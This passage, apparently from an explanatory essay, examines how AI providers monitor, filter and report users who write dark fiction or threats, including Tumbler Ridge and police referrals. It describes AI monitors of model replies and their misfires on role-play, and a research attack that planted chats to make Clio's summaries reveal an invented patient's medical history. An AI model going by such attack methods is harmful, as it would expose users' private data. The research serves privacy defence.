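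To train the monitor, the researchers had one model question several others and collected 47,062 replies. An AI judge labelled each reply three times for each behaviour, and the researchers used the majority label. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with about 92% of them. In the best monitor, a classifier that needs little compute picked out suspicious replies, and the AI judge, which needs more, examined only those. On replies held back for testing, 86% of this monitor's flags were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

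The monitor flagged 1.5% of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In conversations that earlier researchers had collected from people with signs of delusion, the flags came in clusters. After a reply containing a plea for the user to stay, the model's next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to contain another. Akpinar and colleagues take this as support for tracking a model's behaviour over a whole conversation, but they did not test whether the clusters predict harm.

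Fiction made the monitor's results harder to interpret. The researchers had left role-play out of the training material, then tried the monitor on 7,637 Replika messages that users had posted on Reddit. Used alone, the AI judge flagged 26.7% of them for claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of the flagged messages contained actions between asterisks, the usual way of writing stage directions in role-play. A companion that "takes your hand" in a scene is probably playing a character, and a monitor that treats the line as a literal claim would flag a large share of ordinary role-play.

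Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge particular users or conversations, and recommend testing such monitors on artificial and public data so that staff need not read customers' chats. Both matter because a reply can reveal a good deal about the user. If a companion writes "I'm sorry your father hit you", the reply reveals what the user disclosed, even if the monitor never processes the user's own messages. Examining replies also does not protect users if the company punishes them for what the model wrote, as Character.AI did when it banned users in 2025.

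### Ending the conversation

OpenAI announced a harsher measure on 30 October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The company is also working on alerting parents when it pauses a teenager's account for this reason.

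The same announcement included a simple limit on output. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them, regardless of the user's age or "reason for asking". A novelist writing about a real massacre loses only some help with research.

Ending a chat is a borderline case, because the writer loses the session but in principle no staff member needs to see it. Pausing an account is a penalty, since it also shuts the user out of the rest of ChatGPT, and it requires OpenAI to keep count of the ended chats. Someone drafting a thriller in a gunman's voice for several weeks could easily look fixated. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI's post does not define the warning signs. The post also gives no figures for chats ended or accounts paused. OpenAI has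 promised its first report on these safeguards for early 2027.

Ending the chat may also be the wrong response to someone who really is fixated, because it removes a chance to calm them down or suggest help. A model that declines the violent scene but keeps talking would intrude less on the novelist and might do more to help the fixated person.

### Studying conversations in bulk

A provider that leaves its users alone still needs to know roughly what they are doing with its model, if only to find out whether its filters work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system of that name that Anthropic uses for this. Claude reads each conversation in a large sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and uses these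 lists to group the answers. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then writes a title and short description for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

An analyst can therefore see that many people ask Claude to act as Dungeon Master, the narrator of a tabletop role-playing game, without reading anyone's adventure. The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no group that revealed private information. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

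Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety classifiers. The researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with another Claude model's rating of how worrying the group was. The classifiers often flagged harmless conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. In 2021, Latitude said that improving its filter was one reason for having staff read flagged stories. Clio shows that a company can learn at least some of what it needs to improve a filter from groups of conversations.

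### What grouping hides

Grouping hides individual sessions from the analyst, but a model still reads every conversation in the sample. Grouping also hides rare events, because Clio looks for patterns shared by many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot find "a single example of extreme misuse".

For safety work, Anthropic removes much of this protection. It drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can link the results to accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also tells users. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and read flagged conversations. Clio once revealed many accounts using an identical, elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic closed them because they were automated and coordinated, and noted that it does not usually remove an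 account for a single violation of its ban on explicit content. That seems a fair use of the tool, but it is still the usual process of flagging, human review and banning, with a better way of finding suspects. The claim that Clio protects privacy applies to the research version.

The research version, renamed Anthropic Insights, now has outside users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations that the teams never saw. When a study reveals a category of misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped data to its safety staff. The staff cannot identify anyone from that data alone, but they could use it to decide where to point the other version.

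Group titles can also make fiction look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the company's instructions to Claude favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. It advises researchers not to use the descriptions to measure how common a harm is. A group of horror writers could be given an alarming title, and nobody who saw the title could open the stories to check.

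Researchers disagree about how well the grouping protects people. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks with the published groups, and the specialists could not identify a single user. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. They planted chats written to make the summaries reveal the medical history in an invented patient's chat. Knowing the patient's age, sex and one symptom, they succeeded in up to 65% of cases.

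Anthropic considers planting chats impractical because an outsider does not know when a study will take place and the sampling is random. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know more, and that people already send chatbots huge volumes of automated messages. Anthropic is probably right about today's risk to an ordinary writer. The attack still exposes a weakness, because Clio's privacy depends largely on language models following instructions to leave things out.

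### A mathematical guarantee

Google researchers have built a system that does not depend on this. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Take two collections of conversations, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains a conversation the other lacks. For any possible set of published results E, the system M must satisfy

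Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the provider chooses. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is close to zero. If a certain summary had a 10% chance of appearing without a writer's story, including the story can raise that chance to about 27% at most. Anyone who reads the summary therefore learns little about whether the story was there.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise when it forms the groups, measures their size and counts their keywords. Each conversation can contribute only a few keywords from a prepared list, five in the paper's example. The model that writes the final summary sees the most common keywords but not the conversations. By November 2026 Google had applied the method to requests for its Nano Banana image generator (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026).

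The guarantee covers only a single conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) observes that a user with several conversations can affect the grouping and several of the later statistics. Someone with hundreds of role-play sessions would therefore get weaker protection than someone with one, unless the provider limited each user's total contribution.

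Differential privacy also prevents a provider from using the results to catch individual users, which supporters of this position see as an advantage. The provider could learn that sexual role-play had doubled in a month and adjust its filter, but it could not learn who was writing it.

### Encrypted services and home computers

Some companies design their services so that they cannot monitor users. Confer, the sealed-hardware chatbot from Signal's founder, encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and keeps, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*. Outsiders can inspect the program's source code. heise online assumes that Confer uses an openly available model.

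The Swiss email company Proton makes a more limited promise about its chatbot, Lumo. According to Proton's *Lumo*, the company keeps no logs, and only users' own devices can decrypt saved chats. This protects the saved chats, much as NovelAI's encryption does, but it does not by itself stop a server from handling readable text while the model replies.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes it as a way to detect misuse while protecting sensitive conversations from exposure. For a fiction writer, the value of any such system depends mainly on what happens after a detection. If a flag releases the session to a reviewer, a classifier's mistake would expose the writer's private work.

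A user with a suitable computer can avoid providers altogether by running an open model at home. The arrangements leave different controls in place.

| Where the model runs | Who can read the story | What can still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | The provider | The model's training, filters, human review and bans |
| Ordinary servers, with saved chats encrypted under the user's key | The provider, while the model replies | The model's training and filters |
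| Sealed hardware | Only the program inside | The model's training and any filter inside |
| The user's own computer | Only the user | The model's training, until the user alters or replaces the model |

On sealed hardware, an output limit may be the only safeguard left, so a company that wants to offer strong privacy and still refuse some scenes has to build a limit like Latitude's. People who run a model on a home computer can choose to go without even that limit.

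### Whether monitoring drives users away

If strict monitoring pushes people towards unmonitored tools, it may leave providers with less influence over what people write. NovelAI may be an example. Its Discord server drew thousands of people after AI Dungeon's filter appeared, but many of them may have kept using AI Dungeon. Players were also angry about several things, including false flags and poor security, so we can't infer from the number how many left because staff were reading stories.

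Later evidence is no more precise. In *Moderation at the crossroads*, University of Chicago researchers studied online discussions about moderation on AI platforms and found fiction writers complaining that violence was blocked in historical and fantasy stories. One user was afraid of "triggering arbitrary warnings" and ended up "just not using it", but there is no indication that they moved to a less restricted tool. Akpinar and colleagues mention that suppressing content outright can push users towards more permissive platforms, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

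Some people plausibly leave, since alternatives exist and angry users talk about them, but this only partly supports the Walls Approach. A survivor or novelist who objects to being read has less reason to leave a service that has a filter but no human reviewers. Someone determined to produce sexual stories about children will leave because of the filter alone, whether or not the provider adds human review and bans. Monitoring can deter such people from using a large service, as the dark web users who avoided Grok suggest, but a reliable wall would also stop them from getting the text.

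### The victim the wall cannot help

The main objection to the Walls Approach is that it stops a scene without helping any real victim. Suppose a man tells AI Dungeon, as if it were a story, how he is abusing his stepdaughter. The filter withholds the next paragraph, but nobody learns of the abuse, he keeps his account, and the child is no safer. Child-safety organisations could fairly add that the company's software had detected the subject and the company had decided in advance to do nothing more.

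Defenders can reply that a reviewer can rarely tell from the scene whether a child is in danger. Most such text will contain no name or place to check, and the same words could come from an abuser, a survivor or someone with a fantasy. A provider that doesn't read private fiction can still check uploaded images, act on reports and moderate what users publish.

Supporters of limiting the model can also question how well monitoring users protects victims. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. One woman who did the work felt that she was reading people's diaries for a living. If reviewers act too late, users lose privacy with little benefit to victims. But this is partly a staffing problem, and OpenAI could afford a larger team.

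The reply works best for a service like AI Dungeon, where nearly everything is invented, so a flag is weak evidence of a crime. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, where a user may describe a planned attack outside any story and someone may die if the company ignores the warning.

When it withholds the paragraph, even a fiction service could show the number of a child-protection helpline, much as Replika offers a suicide hotline, without recording who saw it. A child typing the story might call, but the stepdaughter in the example would never see the message.

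## The case for warning the police about dangerous users

When a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack, a filter can block the reply, but it can't warn the person in danger. The police can look for a weapon, talk to the user's family or make an arrest. If a provider's reviewers believe that someone is about to be killed, they may be the only people who know of the danger. Supporters of referral say the provider should then call the police, even if this means disclosing text the user thought was private. Few people would object if the company were sure a murder would happen, so the dispute is over how sure it has to be. Much of that dispute concerns a school shooting in Canada.

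### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot eight people dead in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school. About two dozen others were injured, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

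OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

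About a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Management decided against it. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, and no court has tested their account. OpenAI does admit the flag, the ban and the failure to call the police.

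Altman apologised in a local newspaper in April. Victims and their families have sued OpenAI, and so has the province, which wants damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy". The claim is plausible but unproven. A call in June 2025 would have come eight months before the attack, and its effect would have depended on what officers found and how long they stayed involved.

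The case does show how little a ban can achieve by itself. OpenAI's court filing describes her reaction to ChatGPT updates in autumn 2025, so she was still using the service months after the company had banned her. A provider that bans a dangerous user and tells nobody may lose track of them.

### Whether the chats were fiction

Public sources do not establish whether Van Rootselaar wrote any of this as fiction. Press reports mention "scenarios" involving gun violence, which could mean stories, role-play or plans. One family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That sounds less like a story, but it describes an automated flag, and OpenAI says its human reviewers found no imminent plan. O'Leary's letter does not mention fiction.

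According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. So many refusals suggest something other than ordinary help with a thriller. But models also refuse violent fiction, and OpenAI, the defendant, chose to present these figures. The court ordered the plaintiffs to file amended complaints publicly on 8 December, which may settle the question. The two sides were still negotiating over the complete logs.

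If she was writing stories, Tumbler Ridge is an example of violent fiction that came before real violence, though one example can't show how often that happens. If she was making plans, the case is a reason to report plans, but it has little bearing on novelists.

### From the therapist's duty to the company's

The argument that OpenAI had a duty to warn draws on a California case about psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

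Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might have to warn the victim or call the police. The law does not usually require people to protect strangers from a third person, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

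Supporters of extending this duty to chatbot companies can point out that users confide in chatbots in much the same way. OpenAI could see what Van Rootselaar had confided, its staff recognised it as alarming, and calling the police would have taken almost no effort.

On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. It argued that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. The comparison is weak in some respects. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers work from text and the company has hundreds of millions of users. It is also unclear whether Van Rootselaar ever named a victim or a school in the chats.

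But OpenAI was more than a bystander, because it had chosen to search conversations for signs of violence and had asked reviewers to decide whether this account warranted a call to the police. Even if the court finds no legal duty, a company that reads a credible threat and does nothing bears more moral responsibility than one that never looked.

However, if a legal duty began with human review, a company could avoid it by reading nothing, which would suit fiction writers but leave victims without a warning. A company could also report nearly everything its reviewers found worrying to protect itself, which would send police to many innocent people. Even a justified report may not be enough. In the *Tarasoff* case, the psychologist contacted the police, but they let Poddar go.

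### How OpenAI's threshold changed

In 2025 OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. A spokesperson used similar wording to explain why the company had not reported Van Rootselaar.

By the time O'Leary wrote to the minister, OpenAI had loosened its criteria, and a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. The looser version, which OpenAI published on 28 April 2026, sets the threshold at "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It omits the words "serious physical", and OpenAI does not explain whether it meant to include lesser harms.

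O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, which could put it before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have rechecked accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary does not mention any such check.

The old criteria did not protect fiction especially well. A good thriller may specify the target, the gun and the hour of the attack, while a real attacker may write only that everyone at the school deserves to die. No longer requiring these details makes it easier to catch such an attacker. But it also lets reviewers rely more on their impression of the user, and a convincing first-person narrator could easily give them a bad impression of the person writing the story.

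OpenAI's *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October, disclosed more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. That is about two a day and, given OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users, at most about one user in a million. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests. So nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the looser criteria increased the number of referrals, or how many of the people it reported were dangerous.

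OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026, plus 28 emergency requests. OpenAI therefore referred more cases on its own initiative in three months than governments requested content for in six. In its policy on such requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Legal process involves someone outside the company in the decision, whereas OpenAI decides alone whether to make a referral.

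### What happened to the people reported

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it links to two news reports. One, from a Kyrgyz news site citing the BBC, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators allege that for two months he used ChatGPT to talk about killing his son, who was eight, and about attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His case shows what a referral can do, but he would have been arrested around 20 June, so it was probably not among the 200 in the third quarter.

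His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, that is a serious flaw, because the replies may show whether the model treated the exchange as a story, or whether it suggested parts of the plan.

The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes what may be the same case. A man repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend, and police arrested him after OpenAI alerted the FBI. If the summary is accurate, the referral was close to ideal, because there was a real, identifiable person to protect.

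Two referrals by Anthropic are harder to judge. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts one of them, drawing on the San Francisco Standard's reporting. On a Friday in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told the Standard he had been joking. By early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

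The delay is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Perhaps nobody read the message over the weekend, in which case the problem was staffing. The American Prospect adds that Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its internal policy. This limited how much of the man's writing the police saw, but it also prevented them from judging whether he was joking. A better compromise would be to give the police both sides of the threatening exchange, with enough context to understand it, and withhold the rest of the account.

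Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own staff. It had the right to report such a threat, and Brinsa notes that days later security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But a company is not a neutral judge of threats to itself, which is another reason to let the police see the words.

In the second case, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early on 26 September that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, staff read them and the company alerted law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home. She is charged with making written threats, a felony that carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff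 said she told investigators that she used Claude like a diary.

People can write real plans in diaries, so her explanation does not rule out danger, and a new gun is a good reason to check. But she had not sent the threat to the sheriff's office, which learned of it only from Anthropic. Checking whether someone is safe is much easier to defend than prosecuting them for what they wrote to a chatbot.

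Anthropic discloses that it may share users' information without legal process in an emergency involving imminent death or physical harm. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies do not explain who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. OpenAI has published more about its criteria, but neither company has published enough for a novelist to know when a manuscript might lead to a police visit.

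### Police at a writer's door

None of the reports on these cases describes the user as writing a story. That is only mildly reassuring, because the public mostly hears about a referral when it ends in an arrest or a reporter obtains a police record. A novelist who cleared up a misunderstanding with visiting police might prefer to keep quiet about it.

Such a visit could be dangerous as well as embarrassing, because the officers would arrive expecting a gunman and the writer would not know why they had come. Even if it ended peacefully, strangers would have read the draft and the police might keep a record of the visit. An appeal to the provider could restore the account but would not undo any of this.

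Supporters of referral can answer that a missed attack is far worse than an unwarranted police visit. If half of OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months concerned harmless people, such visits would wrong a hundred people, but many of us would accept that to prevent another Tumbler Ridge. This seems right as long as the number stays small and the other referrals prevent violence. OpenAI has not shown that they do. The number may also grow, because the lawsuits seek damages for a company's failure to give a warning, and a provider that fears such suits has good reason to report doubtful cases.

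OpenAI says the report it has promised for early 2027 will include anonymised examples and supporting data. It has not committed to publishing how many referrals led police to someone who posed no threat. Police may not always tell the company what they found, but even a partial figure would be more informative than the total number of referrals.

### People who stop confiding

William Clark, one of the dissenting judges in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients would avoid treatment or hold back if they could not trust their therapist to keep what they said private. Some of the people who most needed help would go without it, and violence might increase. Something similar could happen with chatbots. A man frightened by his thoughts of hurting his wife may tell a chatbot because he can't face telling a person, but if he expects the police to come, he may not tell anyone.

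OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument for users at risk of suicide. In 2025 it kept conversations about self-harm out of its police referrals and directed those users to help instead. But some users are a danger to both themselves and others, as Van Rootselaar was when she killed herself as well as other people.

Her case gives little reason to hope that a sympathetic model can dissuade a dangerous person from violence. If OpenAI's figures are right, ChatGPT recommended professional help more than 500 times and she still carried out the attack. OpenAI also says that she disliked the newer updates, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Some dangerous users will evidently leave once a model stops cooperating, and fear of the police could drive others away too. No one knows how many harmless people would also stop confiding in a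 model because of that fear.

A higher threshold for reporting would lessen this drawback. Someone with violent fantasies could still discuss them if users could trust a provider to report only credible plans against real people. They would have much less reason to feel safe if the threshold were vague and flexible.

### The logs in court

A referral can also turn private writing into evidence that other people read. Tumbler Ridge shows that this can happen even without a referral from the company. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI refused to give the province Van Rootselaar's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). After the victims and the province sued, OpenAI and the other defendants asked the court to keep the logs sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications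 and the province's privacy law.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons on 3 December. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and references to living third parties, but refused to seal the entire chats. News coverage had already made much of the material public.

The public has an interest in learning what OpenAI knew before eight people died. A writer whom the police wrongly suspected would have a much stronger claim to secrecy, and Corley's order does not decide what would happen to that writer's drafts. But the risk of disclosure comes mainly from storing the text. A provider that never calls the police can still have to produce stored chats when someone sues, so a policy against referrals would not keep them private.

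### Telling someone closer to the user

Some cases may call for alerting a parent or friend rather than the police. When OpenAI alerts parents that a teenager with a linked account may be in acute distress, it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe and does not show them the conversations. In July 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI began also alerting parents when it closed a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

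A parent may know things that a reviewer at OpenAI doesn't, such as that a daughter is writing a horror novel or that she has been asking about the family's guns. If the alarm is false, an awkward conversation at home is usually much better than a police visit. But alerting an abusive parent could put the child at risk, especially if the flagged story is about the abuse.

The alerts to parents can also fail, as a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found. And a parent cannot always stop an attack. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account before it introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. An alert in June might have gone to her mother, who could have sought help but was among the people she later killed.

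In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon let adult users choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. This respects privacy better than a referral to the police, because the user agrees to it in advance and picks the recipient. It should work best for people who fear a crisis and want a friend to know. But someone planning a murder is unlikely to sign up, and a friend's phone call cannot replace the police when an attack may be hours away.

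If a case is worrying but not urgent, the provider could also ask the user what they are writing before it tells anyone else. A novelist could explain in a sentence, but an attacker could lie just as easily, so the provider should give the answer little weight if the chats also contain a real name, a recent gun purchase or a date. Without those signs, asking first would spare some writers a police visit with little added risk to anyone.

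## Does dark fiction predict real harm?

A provider that blocks dark fiction to prevent abuse, or reads it to find dangerous people, assumes that the fiction is somehow connected to real harm. Writing it might make a person more dangerous, or it might have no effect on the writer but be a sign that they were already dangerous.

The right policy depends on whether writing dark scenes makes people dangerous or is only a sign of danger. If it makes them dangerous, limiting the model's output removes part of the cause, and nobody has to read a session. If it is only a sign, blocking the scenes protects no one, and the sign is useful only if somebody sees it and acts. A study that finds only a correlation between dark fiction and offending cannot establish which is true.

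### Sexual fiction and offending against children

Psychologists use the term "fictional sexual material" for written stories, drawings, virtual characters and sex dolls. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, reviewed the evidence on such use and found very little data. Research on ordinary pornography gives conflicting results, and some of it links pornography to sexual aggression only in men who have other risk factors. The closest evidence came from owners of childlike dolls, who expressed less inclination to abuse a child than non-owners who were also attracted to children. That fits the idea that a substitute can help, but the finding may not apply to stories, and the owners may have differed from the non-owners before they bought a doll.

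There are also two reasons to expect fantasy to encourage offending, which *Validating the Utility of the Wilson Sex Fantasy Questionnaire* credits to the researchers Bartels and Gannon. Fantasising may increase desire, because masturbation relieves it briefly but strengthens it in the medium term. Fantasising may also create "behavioral scripts", or plans that a person could later act out. Scripts seem the greater worry with AI role-play, where the user practises what to say and gets an answer. But according to the paper, researchers have not yet established in detail how fantasising influences offending.

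The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials* (Lievesley and Harper, 2026), which reports two surveys of people attracted to children. In the first, with 265 participants, more than half fantasised about children daily or almost daily, and use of fictional material was relatively common. In the second, with 733 participants, heavier users of fictional sexual material about children reported greater willingness to offend, but this link did not hold once the analysis took other factors into account. Willingness was higher among people who thought sex between adults and children was acceptable, and lower among people who were sexually satisfied.

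This counts against the simple view that the material itself drives people to offend, but it doesn't rule out escalation. Ó Ciardha and colleagues worry that abusive material makes the next step easier to excuse. If they are right, the material causes harm by making attitudes more permissive, and an analysis that holds attitudes constant could miss that effect. The finding about satisfaction gives some support to the opposite view, that an outlet helps, but only if fiction leaves people satisfied. The survey also measured what people said they were willing to do rather than what they did, and its result applies to fictional material in general, not to written stories alone.

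Claims that viewing images leads to worse offences often rest on weaker evidence. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders* collected press reports about people caught with cartoon or computer-generated images. One man, who had more than 30,000 images and 600 videos, said he could see himself going on to worse offences. His fear should be taken seriously, but a sample of people who were caught can't show how common such escalation is. His case also may not apply to written fiction, since his collection was not text.

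### Whether sexual thoughts mark out offenders

Evidence that fantasy is a sign of danger is somewhat stronger. *Men Presenting With Sexual Thoughts of Children or Coercion* (Turner-Moore and Waterman, 2017) compared 93 men in an English prison for sexual offences, 93 in the same prison for other offences, and 93 from the community with no record of serious crime. The men answered questions anonymously on a computer. They reported how many times out of ten their sexual thoughts involved children, defined as anyone under 16. They also answered questions about thoughts of forcing someone to have sex, or pretending to.

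Turner-Moore and Waterman tested whether sexual thoughts were linked to offending by comparing the three groups, comparing men at higher and lower risk of offending within the groups, and looking at the number of victims. Sexual thoughts about children were related to offending, but thoughts with coercive themes generally were not. The study therefore gives little support for a monitor that treats every story about rape as a warning.

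The men also described their thoughts in detail, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into types by whose emotions appeared in them. For thoughts about children, the type was not significantly related to whether a man had offended, which is discouraging for attempts to identify abusers from how a scene is written. For thoughts of coercing someone, there was a marginal link, in that scenes where the other person never consents were more common than expected among the sexual offenders.

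The study concerns thoughts rather than texts, and a novelist may write a scene without finding it arousing. The researchers also questioned the prisoners after their crimes, so some of the thoughts may have been memories. Because they chose equal numbers of offenders and non-offenders, the results cannot show what proportion of men with these thoughts go on to abuse a child.

Looking for sexual interest in children would also miss many abusers. Lievesley and colleagues cite estimates that this interest is the main or only motive for roughly 25 to 50% of people imprisoned for sexually abusing children. Many people with this interest never offend.

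### What attackers disclose beforehand

Threat assessment means judging whether a worrying person is preparing an attack. Researchers in this field pay close attention to "leakage", telling a third party about an intended attack. In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States from 1966 to 2019. Nearly half had leaked their plans, and 44.3% of those had disclosed specific plans for a mass shooting.

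Leakage was more common among attackers who had received counselling or been suicidal. Peterson and colleagues suggest that it may be a cry for help and recommend responding with mental health care. Their finding is a good reason to take a stated plan seriously, and it supports offering help rather than only closing an account.

It is less clear that a story counts as leakage. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a systematic review, distinguishes leakage from the broader category of "leaking", which includes any statement or behaviour that reveals fantasies or thoughts about committing an offence. A violent story could count as leaking, but only if people who might disapprove could notice it in time to intervene. A story written in a private session meets that condition only because the provider can read it.

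Even if all 170 attackers had written violent stories, the study would not show how likely the author of a violent story is to attack. Peterson and colleagues started with attackers and looked back at what they had disclosed, so the study could at best estimate P(story | attack), the chance that an attacker had written a violent story. A provider needs P(attack | story), the chance that someone who wrote such a story will attack. To estimate that, a researcher would also have to count the people who wrote violent stories and hurt nobody. Since violent stories are common and mass shootings very rare, P(attack | story) must be tiny even if P(story | attack) is large.

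*Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* similarly points out that many people show warning signs, such as feeling isolated, resenting insults or blaming others for their problems, but only a tiny fraction carry out a shooting. The paper still describes leakage as perhaps the most critical sign, and notes that it can take the form of a joke.

Some attackers give no useful warning. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examined the online posts of Robert Bowers, who attacked a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. The only post that qualified as leakage appeared about a minute before the attack.

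### Violent writing at school

For decades, American schools have treated violent fiction as a warning sign. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, police around the country arrested several students over violent stories, poems or art, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boy's 'Violent Poem' Conviction Is Appealed*.

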